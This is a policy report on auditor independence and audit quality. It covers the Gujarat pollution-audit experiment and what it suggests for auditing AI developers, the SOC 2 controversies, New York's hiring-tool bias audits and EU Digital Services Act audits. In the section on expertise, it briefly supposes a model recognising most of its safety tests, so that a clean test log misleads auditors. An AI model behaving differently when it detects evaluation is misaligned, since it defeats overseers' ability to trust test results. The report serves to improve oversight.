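Accountants have the most detailed independence rules. Where the AICPA's code of conduct does not directly address a relationship, accountants must identify threats to their independence, judge how serious they are and apply safeguards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*. If no safeguard is good enough, they must turn down the work. Maner Costerisan's *Peer Review Newsletter* reports that the AICPA has proposed changes to the rules for firms with complex ownership structures, including those backed by private equity. An investor could, for example, own part of both an audit firm and the AI company it audits.

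Certification bodies may not advise a client on the management system they certify, which is a simpler defence against one common conflict of interest. ISO/IEC 42006 adds competence requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. But the client still chooses and pays the certification body, so a lenient body may attract more business until its accreditation body notices.

Research evaluators such as METR, which took no payment for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, avoid much of the conflict of interest that fees create. But an evaluator known for its access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that grants it. This does not always prevent criticism, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports. The lack of supervision is a larger problem, since no outside body routinely inspects a research evaluator's files or can take away its licence.

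### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring plants likely to pollute to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

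*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that already had many of the safeguards a reformer might suggest. Audit teams had four members with degrees in relevant sciences and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could close a plant that broke the rules and strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

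The safeguards did not work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $210 to $320. Plants that disclosed what they paid had spent about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses and moved into consulting because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court, unsuccessfully, to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

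The researchers then worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants in two regions, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the rest stayed in the old system. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
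- Technical staff from other institutions, mostly engineering colleges, measured the pollution again after a random 20% of visits (a back-check). Half of these repeat measurements took place within six days.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third 35,000.

Under the old system, false reports tended to put emissions just below the legal limit. For particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of back-check readings. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), a news article about the experiment, 59% of plants were breaking the particulate limit, but standard audits cited only 7% of plants for it. Across all pollutants, 29% of standard audits wrongly reported that emissions were legal.

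The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to submit a false reading, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network involved in the experiment. In response, the plants cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the fall. The stricter scrutiny did not force more of the treated plants to close, although the researchers had worried that it would.

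The reform also left some problems in place. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while back-checks found 14% there. The gap had shrunk from 54 percentage points to 25, but many readings were still suspicious. In each group and year, between 26% and 36% of plants submitted no audit report, and most of them went unpunished.

In a second part of the experiment, government inspectors visited some plants about four times a year instead of twice. They found more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that this was because there were still several steps between an inspection and any penalty.

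In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits whom. It also set a fixed price for audits, which the plants pay. 3ie (2019), which funded the evaluation, lists this reform as one of the uses of the evaluation's evidence.

Some doubted that the experiment would work at full scale. The blog gulzar05 (2017) points out that the researchers raised the pool's money themselves, checked the auditors and tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. gulzar05 (2015) had questioned whether the state could supervise such a system as well as the researchers had. Charging the plants a fixed price answers the concern about money. The concern about supervision is harder to dismiss, because the 80% and 28% figures come from the experiment, not the later statewide scheme.

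### From factories to AI developers

The conflict of interest transfers to AI most easily. An AI developer that chooses its auditor can drop one who finds too many problems, just as a dye works could. AI audit results could also cluster just below a limit, as the readings did. If a developer must show that a model gives dangerous help in no more than 1% of attempts, and the results of a dozen audits are all 0.8% or 0.9%, someone should repeat the tests.

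Random assignment is harder to carry over to AI auditing because there are few clients and few qualified auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more interested auditors than the experiment could use. Suppose only four organisations can audit six frontier developers. If two of the four advise one developer and a third has invested in it, only the fourth is eligible to audit that developer, so a random draw would always pick it. An independent body could still assign the auditor, which would stop the developer from choosing its own.

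Back-checks would also have to change. Repeating 20% of six audits a year means repeating about one, so a developer could go several years without having an audit repeated. It would be better to repeat a fifth of the work within every audit. A second team could rerun some of the model tests, retrace a sample of log entries and interview a few of the same employees. The developer would have to preserve the audited version of the model for the second team to use.

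Paying auditors for accuracy would suit numerical tests, because a second team can check the results by repeating the measurement. Two teams that measure the soot in the same chimney a few days apart should get similar results, and two teams that run the same 2,000 prompts on the same model usually will too. But they might reasonably disagree about whether a safety case is convincing, so paying for accuracy on such judgments would mostly reward auditors for agreeing with whoever checks their work.

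The consequences of a back-check also matter more than its probability. If an auditor has a one in five chance of being back-checked, lying is profitable on average unless the loss from getting caught is more than five times the gain. The gain includes future fees from a grateful client, which auditors can rarely expect when they are assigned at random. An auditor of AI systems who expects to audit the same developer for ten years has much more to gain by keeping it happy.

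It is also unclear which change in Gujarat did the most to make auditors more honest. The new fee was nearly twice what plants had paid on average under the old system, so some auditors may have become more honest because they could now afford to take the measurements. AI auditors whose budgets were too small to run the tests would have the same problem, whoever paid them.

In the experiment, plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to penalise them, and the state did use the audits to enforce its laws. If an AI developer faces no consequence for an unfavourable report, a more honest auditor may produce better information without changing the developer's behaviour. Customers and investors might impose consequences themselves, but only if they can read the report.

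### "Fast and easy" SOC 2 reports

The SOC 2 market has elaborate professional rules, but in 2026 the AICPA still had to deal with doubts about the quality of SOC 2 reports. Much of the concern involves software vendors that help companies prepare for an examination. Their tools connect to a company's systems and collect evidence automatically, so the company doesn't have to send its auditor dozens of screenshots. Most of the vendors are not accounting firms, so they cannot sign the opinion. Some refer their customers to networks of accountants who can.

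In February, the AICPA's *Journal of Accountancy* published "Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility", a critical account of the market for SOC compliance tools. Dozens of vendors now sell these tools, and some promise compliance within weeks or even hours. The article warns that a small number of accountants might sign very large numbers of reports, and that rushed auditors may rely too much on what the client tells them. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said of some reports that "you can compare any five" and find them identical except for the client's logo.

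Most of the critics in the article work for established audit firms that compete with the cheap ones, so they have an interest in persuading buyers that good work costs more. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. A ten-person company with one product may not need a long examination, and software can legitimately shorten it further, but identical risk assessments for companies with different risks are much harder to explain.

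An April article on ethics, also in the Journal of Accountancy, described contract terms that could compromise an auditor. A vendor might sell the examination as part of a package and set the auditor's fee, impose a deadline regardless of how much evidence the auditor needs, or charge the auditor for access to that evidence. Some contracts forbid the vendor and the auditor to disparage each other, which could stop an auditor from telling a client that the vendor's tool missed something. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one vendor may also find it hard to issue an unfavourable opinion, because the vendor controls the supply of future clients even though it doesn't pay for the opinion.

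The AICPA supervises this work mainly through peer review, in which one accounting firm inspects another's procedures and a selection of its engagements. About 15,000 firms take part, according to Maner Costerisan. The weakness is that the firm under review chooses its reviewer, and AICPA guidance (2026) covers what a firm should ask when choosing one. A reviewer can fail a firm, but a firm that expects trouble has a reason to look for a lenient reviewer, just as a Gujarati factory had a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

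In May, the AICPA alerted peer reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as implausibly short engagements, may respond by comparing about five files from different partners with one another and with earlier reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because nobody adapted them to the client, the engagements are "nonconforming", meaning they fall materially short of professional standards.

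Comparing a firm's reports is the right way to catch templated ones, because a template looks fine until the reviewer sees a second copy. If half of a firm's reports come from the same template, five random files have an 81% chance of including at least two copies. Comparison is much weaker against an auditor who writes original reports but skips the tests. To catch that, the reviewer would have to go back to the client's systems and repeat some of the work.

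From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work. In some cases, a subject expert checks the peer reviewer's conclusion about an engagement. This "enhanced oversight" is the closest thing in the system to a Gujarat back-check, though the expert checks the reviewer's judgment of the auditor's file and does not retest the client's controls. The AICPA is also exploring a SOC Quality Center, which could give participating firms a badge of quality that might help buyers, provided that firms could lose it.

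### The inquiry and the allegations against Delve

The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* services page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It promises to act against any members among the auditors involved who broke professional standards, skipped peer review or had no licence, and it refers unlicensed firms to state boards of accountancy where appropriate. The AICPA can discipline accountants who are members, but it cannot discipline the software vendor, which is not an accountant.

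Press reports in the spring covered allegations against Delve, a startup that sells compliance software. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that articles by a pseudonymous former client accused the company of generating fake compliance reports and using supposedly American auditors that were shells for foreign certification mills. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers announced they were moving to rival platforms.

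Delve denies the allegations. Its founders called the articles a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that the company issues no reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions. Delve says customers may bring their own auditor or pick one from its network. It attributes the similarities between reports to standard frameworks, and says its ready-made board minutes and policies are templates for customers to correct, not fake evidence.

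The reply is plausible on several points. Many companies do adopt similar controls, and a template for board minutes is harmless if the board meets and somebody records what happened. Delve says it provides a draft report for customers to edit, and that auditors then test the controls and issue the final version. A buyer would still want to know what the draft contains. It is unobjectionable if it contains only the system description and management's controls, which are management's responsibility. The auditor's tests and results should not be written up before the auditor has done the work.

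A failure of this kind would hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certifications turn out to be flawed, liability may fall on the companies that relied on them. KPMG, which sells these examinations, writes in *Beyond checkbox* that when an auditor breaks the independence rules, the audited company is left with a report that nobody believes. Honest companies therefore have good reason to ask who introduced the auditor, who set the fee and how many reports each partner signs.

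### Two kinds of expertise

Better supervision would not help much if the auditor did not understand the subject. Accountants know how to test controls and judge whether evidence is complete, while technical evaluators know what a model can do and how people attack it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI assurance needs both kinds of expertise and that neither background qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. Desai runs an audit firm that sells this work, but the argument is right.

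An accountant and a technical evaluator could each audit an AI developer carefully and miss problems the other would catch. Suppose the developer shows them a log of 2,000 tests in which its model never helped with a cyberattack. The accountant would probably ask whether the log was complete, whether the tests came before the release and whether customers were using the same version. But the accountant might not realise that the model had recognised most of the tests, or that a small amount of fine-tuning would have changed the results. The technical evaluator would think of both, but might accept the developer's list of models without comparing it with the bills for computing power.

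Few organisations have both testing and auditing skills. Even AIUC-1 splits the work between AIUC's testers and an outside audit firm. This is sensible, but somebody has to understand both parts well enough to notice a gap between them. An accountant who signed the conclusion but couldn't follow a hired expert's reasoning would be solely responsible for work they had taken on trust.

For a large developer, a joint team with two leaders seems best for now. An assurance specialist would sign for the completeness and reliability of the evidence, and a technical specialist would sign for what the tests imply about the model. Both would have to agree on the overall conclusion, and the report would name them. For a small company like Tolliver, one accountant who has learned to rerun the refund tests is probably enough.

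Supervisors need these skills too. A peer reviewer from an ordinary accounting firm could tell whether an AI auditor had documented a test, but perhaps not whether the test made sense. The few people who could are likely to work for the auditor's competitors, its clients or organizations friendly to it.

### Proposed remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Auditors would have to publish their fees, investments, consulting work and sources of clients. Research evaluators would also have to disclose any free computing they receive and any limits on what they may publish. Disclosure works best for ties that readers would not otherwise suspect. It does less about the ordinary conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. In Gujarat, everybody knew that the plants paid the auditors, and the reports were still false.

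Someone who designed a developer's access controls will find it hard to report that they are badly designed. A ban on auditing one's own advice would remove this conflict. It would affect AIUC, which helps companies close gaps before it tests their agents and issues their certificates. It would also leave developers with fewer auditors to choose from, since the people who understand a developer's systems have often advised that developer. Each firm could decide at the start whether to advise or audit a given developer, and then keep to that role for several years.

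Rotation limits how long an auditor works for one client, and so how close the two can become. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, because a plant could choose another obliging auditor. In AI, a new team may also need months to learn a developer's systems. Replacing only the lead auditor every few years would preserve more knowledge. An independent body should choose the replacement, or the rule will achieve little.

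The evidence most directly supports paying auditors through a pool. If six developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, and repeating a fifth of the work cost proportionally, the pool would need about $7.2 million a year plus administration. Developers could contribute according to their spending on training. They could easily afford this, but agreeing on who controls the pool would be harder. If the developers appointed its managers, they could still choose lenient auditors together. A pool seems less necessary for thousands of small SOC 2 clients, where random back-checks of auditors might do more for the same money.

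Licensing would keep out people who are plainly unqualified and let an overseer remove auditors by revoking their licences. Licensing alone would not make auditors honest, as the certified teams in Gujarat showed. A badly designed licence could also exclude useful people. If only accountants could sign AI audits, the best technical evaluators would have to work for them, and a licence that required machine-learning expertise would shut out accountants in the same way. Licensing organisations instead of individuals, and requiring a mix of skills on each team, would avoid both problems.

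An audit standards board could set minimum requirements for audits, such as the least access an auditor may accept and how to report evidence the company withheld. Without common standards, a careful auditor who asks for three months loses business to one who asks for three weeks. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN calls for rules for AI auditors, partly because they would protect good auditors from being undercut. Sullivan's argument may be right even though A-LIGN would benefit from such rules.

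The board's main difficulty would be setting standards quickly enough. The AICPA's rewrite of its attestation standards, for example, would take effect more than three years after it was proposed. That delay is acceptable for rules on independence and documentation but too long for rules on how to test a model, so a board should set general duties itself and let a technical committee update the test methods every few months.

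A public overseer could do more than a professional association. The PCAOB inspects the auditors of US public companies and can penalise them, and the firm under inspection does not choose the inspector. According to NASBA's *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies*, conduct behind a PCAOB or Securities and Exchange Commission case may give a state board grounds to act against an accountant's licence. An overseer for frontier AI would have only a few audits to supervise, so it could inspect every one rather than a sample. But it would compete with developers and auditors for the same scarce experts, and it might hire people who hoped to return to industry. It would also need the power to impose penalties promptly, since extra inspections without them did little to reduce air pollution in Gujarat.

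Whether such an overseer is worthwhile depends on how much people rely on the audits. For voluntary reports that few customers read, peer review with stronger back-checks might be enough. If governments let developers release dangerous models based on an audit, the final supervisor should not be a private association whose members need the developers' business. The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessments but, as Desai points out, does not define who may perform them or what independence requires.

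Liability would make auditors pay for some of the harm their mistakes cause. US states differ on when readers of a SOC 2 report who have no contract with the accountant can sue for negligence. If intended users had a clear right to recover losses from a careless audit, firms would be less likely to sign reports they have barely read. Liability would work best for moderate losses that can be traced to the audit, such as the cost of a data breach that followed a test the auditor falsely claimed to have done.

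Auditor liability would work much less well for catastrophes. An audit firm with $20 million in assets and insurance can lose no more than that, whether its negligence contributes to $20 million of damage or $20 billion. Unlimited liability might also drive out competent firms, or lead them to write opinions so narrow and hedged that nobody could rely on them. A legislature could cap damages for honest mistakes and remove the cap for auditors who invent evidence or knowingly conceal a failure. It could also require auditors to carry insurance, although insurers would have to price risks with hardly any record of past losses.

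## What legally required algorithm audits have produced

Fee pools and public overseers for AI auditors are still proposals, but two laws have required independent audits of algorithms for several years. New York City requires them for software that screens job applicants, and the European Union requires them for very large online platforms and search engines. Under both laws, the audited company hires and pays the auditor.

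### How the New York audit works

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The auditor must at least test whether a tool selects people of some races, ethnicities or sexes less often than others, whatever the employer intended. Since July 2023, the city has enforced the law's requirements that employers using such a tool have had it audited within the past year, make information about the audit public, and notify candidates. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

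The main result is each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool screens 200 applicants and passes 76 on to a recruiter, the selection rate is 38%.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 50 | 22 | 44% | 1.00 |
| White men | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.91 |
| Black men | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.91 |
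| Black women | 50 | 14 | 28% | 0.64 |

The tool selects 36% of women and 40% of men, a ratio of 0.90. It selects 34% of Black applicants and 42% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.81. Neither ratio shows that it selects Black women at less than two-thirds the rate of white women, so auditors must also calculate ratios for combinations of race and sex.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that someone should investigate. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so this employer could publish the 0.64 and keep using the tool.

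Small groups make the ratios unreliable. Even with 50 people in each group, chance could explain much of the gap in the table. The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, but it hides the results for some of the people most exposed to discrimination.

Most employers rent these tools from vendors, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor has access to the vendor's training data. An employer may rely on data pooled from several of the vendor's customers if it contributes its own. The pooled ratio may then be a poor measure of how the tool treats that employer's applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

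### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

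The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers such as warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. When the researchers later wrote to the employers, they received 26 replies, which led them to two more audits that a real applicant would probably also have missed.

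The study cannot establish whether the 5% rate reflects widespread violations, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

Suppose two employers rent the same résumé-scoring tool and combine its score with interviews and references, using weights that applicants can't see. The first employer weights the score at 50%, the interview at 30% and references at 20%, so it needs an audit. The second weights them at 35%, 40% and 25%, so it doesn't need one as long as the score never overrules the other factors.

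The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but does not know about the law.
- It has decided that its tool is out of scope.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but keeps it private.
- It sends notices by email or post.
- It has posted the documents where people are unlikely to find them.

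Only some of these reasons are lawful. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell which reason applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply, and all 23 may be right.

The number of employers that use a covered tool is unknown. If 10% of the 267 employers did, about 27 needed an audit, and the 14 published audits would mean that roughly half complied. If 50% did, only about one in ten complied. Both estimates assume that every employer with an audit needed one, but one employer posted its audit with a disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

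### Why the published ratios look good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but there are good reasons to doubt that hiring tools in general do this well. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several audit firms said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. At least one employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

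Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad result. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.64 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence. The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are, although nobody can say by how much.

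Employers also left out 20% of the ratios because they covered groups that made up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

The law has had some effect on employers' choices. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. Whether that reduced discrimination depends on whether the recruiters who replaced the tools discriminate less. No law requires those recruiters' selection rates to be public.

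### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reviewed the law's first two years of enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

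This is the closest thing in the New York record to a Gujarat back-check, and it suggests the agency missed most of the problems in the documents it read. But the 32 companies had all published audits, so neither count covers employers that published nothing, where the most serious violations are likely to be.

The agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

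The agency replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The point about resources is fair, but having few complaints is weak evidence of compliance when the hotline loses most of them and applicants often don't know that a tool scored them. The agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

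According to the Comptroller, the law allows the agency to investigate without a complaint, but the agency rarely did so. *Null Compliance* had described the agency as having no such power, a common belief.

Enforcement may be getting stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the agency to act more aggressively in general, now that it has a new commissioner and more money and staff. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Connecticut's 2026 law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about hiring tools but does not require bias audits, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases.

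### What the EU requires of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services handle illegal content, advertising and other sources of harm. Under Article 37, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Their duties range from simple ones, such as giving authorities a point of contact, to very broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and threats to children and fundamental rights.

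*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance". Accountants use the same term for the higher of their two levels of assurance, so a few interviews and a review of policies should not be enough to reach it.

The auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion. A positive opinion with comments still means that the company complied, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. So it is milder than a qualified opinion in a SOC 2 report. A negative conclusion on a single duty normally makes the overall opinion negative.

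The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules on selecting auditors, cooperating with them, choosing methods and writing reports. Auditors must state their criteria and, if they have reasonable doubts, run tests, including on algorithms. For systemic risks, they must analyse whether the company identified the risks diligently and whether its countermeasures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. As written, these rules require much more than checking that a procedure exists.

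If the audit opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has a month to write an "audit implementation report" setting out the measures it will take. It may reject a recommendation, but must explain why and describe any alternative measures. It must also publish the audit report within three months.

### The results of the first rounds

The first reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. Every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. In the second round, a year later, 23 services published reports. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat a positive one with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat a fully positive one (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall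 opinion.

Compliance looks worse in the overall opinions than in the detailed results. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts opinions on individual duties. Between the two rounds, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works, but its figures also vary widely between duties. The table shows the second round.

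| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give authorities a point of contact | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep the documents behind risk assessments | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Assess systemic risks every year | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Promptly tell people who report content what was decided | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

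An auditor can tell whether a platform was late in answering a report of an illegal post by comparing the dates of the report and the reply. The duty to reduce systemic risks has no such deadline or threshold, so an auditor who is unsure can write a comment instead of a negative opinion. The audit results therefore don't show that platforms are better at reducing systemic risks than at answering people who report illegal posts.

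The improvement between the rounds is also hard to interpret. Four services were new in the second round, and KPMG's yearly shares exclude the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor gives negative opinions on five of a platform's 50 duties and a year later reaches no conclusion on those five, the share of negative opinions falls from 10% to zero, even though the platform may have changed nothing.

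### Different auditors, different answers

Auditors disagree most sharply about whether to give an opinion on duties that the European Commission is already investigating. In the first round, auditors declined to give an opinion on parts of the systemic risk duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The consulting firm FTI, which audited X, gave its opinion despite an open investigation and was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on those duties.

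*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes FTI's specific objections. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but did not provide it. X also has a policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. It presented this policy only as a safeguard, while FTI expected it to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risk.

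In the second round, auditors disagreed about how open investigations should affect the overall opinion. X's new auditor, BDO, gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although it had reached no negative conclusion on any single duty. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. The overall results differed mostly because the auditors followed different rules, so they don't show that X did worse on its audit.

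Auditors sometimes reach the same conclusion even though they interpret a legal requirement differently. Platforms must let users declare that a post is commercial, for example when a company has paid an influencer to recommend a product. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares the reports on eight platforms and finds that auditors understood this duty differently and checked it with different levels of rigour, though all eight platforms passed.

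### The critics and the auditors' replies

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) criticizes auditors for skipping duties that were under investigation, failing to set real criteria, testing little, checking the procedures for assessing systemic risks instead of the substance of the assessments, and avoiding judgments about recommender systems, the software that decides what each user sees. Most of the examples come from EY's reports on Facebook and YouTube.

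EY wrote that it could not obtain enough evidence for an opinion on the duties it skipped, because the Commission's investigations might present significant contrary evidence. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO recommends this approach in many cases. EY, KPMG and Deloitte performed 17 of the first 19 audits, so their shared view largely determined what the public learned.

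The argument has some merit, because an auditor who knows that important evidence exists elsewhere should be careful. But EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, and an investigation does not prove that the Commission has evidence the company lacks. Auditors could give an opinion on the evidence they have seen and warn readers about the investigation. FTI's audit of X shows that this can be done. Albert suspects that auditors mainly fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear would be understandable, but the public is left without an opinion on the duties it probably cares about most.

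EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, bars EY from giving opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report leaves Meta to define ambiguous terms. Facebook defines "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours, and a frequent offender as a user who breaks the rules seven times in a year. Frequent offenders face a 24-hour restriction. Publishing these definitions is useful because outsiders can now argue about them. But an auditor who accepts them without challenge is checking whether Facebook follows its own reading of the law.

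To assess whether a company acted "without undue delay," an auditor has to decide roughly how long is too long, even though accountants are right that they are not courts. When FTI checked whether X's terms were in plain language, it applied readability tests and named its benchmark, so readers could see the benchmark and X could dispute it.

EY stated that it gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms, because they may contain bias and may not work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. These are good reasons to warn readers that an audit may miss something, but they are also why people want the algorithms audited. In the second round, auditors reached no negative conclusions on the separate duties about recommender systems. Those duties mainly concern explaining how the systems work and offering a version without profiling, so this result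 does not mean that the systems are safe.

Transparency data has similar problems. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the reports on all 19 services in the first round and found significant problems with how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

### What happened after negative findings

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. In its implementation report, X cited the Commission's investigation, the unclear law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO for the second round, and BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The negative findings on systemic risks therefore don't appear in X's latest audit, though there is no published evidence that X fixed the problems.

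X was free to replace a critical auditor with one whose industry group advises against giving opinions in such cases. It may have had other reasons for the change, and some audit laws require companies to rotate auditors. Only one other service, AliExpress, changed auditors between the first two rounds.

Keeping the same auditor does not guarantee change either. FTI also audits Pornhub, and in 2026 it found for the second year in a row that the site did not comply with its duty to protect minors. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). FTI rejected the argument, but only regulators can penalise the company.

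The Commission has begun to impose penalties. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, and has since fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. It is hard to credit the audits with either fine, because the Commission opened its investigation of X before the first audits existed and bases its decisions on its own findings.

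Smaller changes may be more common. KPMG reports that platforms have made short-term corrections to how they handle reports of illegal content, but that evidence of lasting improvement is limited.

### The two laws compared

| | New York's Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A fixed formula with no pass mark | Legal duties, many of them open to interpretation |
| Coverage | Employers judge whether their tools are covered | The Commission names each service |
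| Publication | A summary on the employer's own website | The audit report and the company's response |
| After a bad result | No duty to change the tool | Act on the recommendations or justify refusing; possible fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

The difference in coverage has the clearest effect. Because the Commission publishes the names of the services it regulates, KPMG could identify two, Temu and XNXX, that had not published a report by December 2025. Nobody can identify the companies with missing audits in New York this way. Lawmakers who want outsiders to be able to tell when a required audit is missing should name the companies that need one, or at least define coverage by facts that outsiders can check.

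Neither approach to criteria has worked especially well. New York's formula produces numbers that anyone can compare, but it doesn't require auditors to decide whether a result is acceptable. EU auditors must decide, but where the law is vague they have often avoided doing so or used the company's own definitions. More specific guidance may help. Scott and Jahangir found in the 2026 reports that most companies began comparing their own practices with the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors after these were published in July 2025. Although the guidelines are not binding, they give auditors something more concrete to test against than "appropriate and proportionate measures".

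The EU's publication rules are also better than New York's. Outsiders know about X's refusal only because X had to publish both the audit and its reply. In New York, an employer can make a report hard to find on its website or take it down, and the city keeps no central collection.

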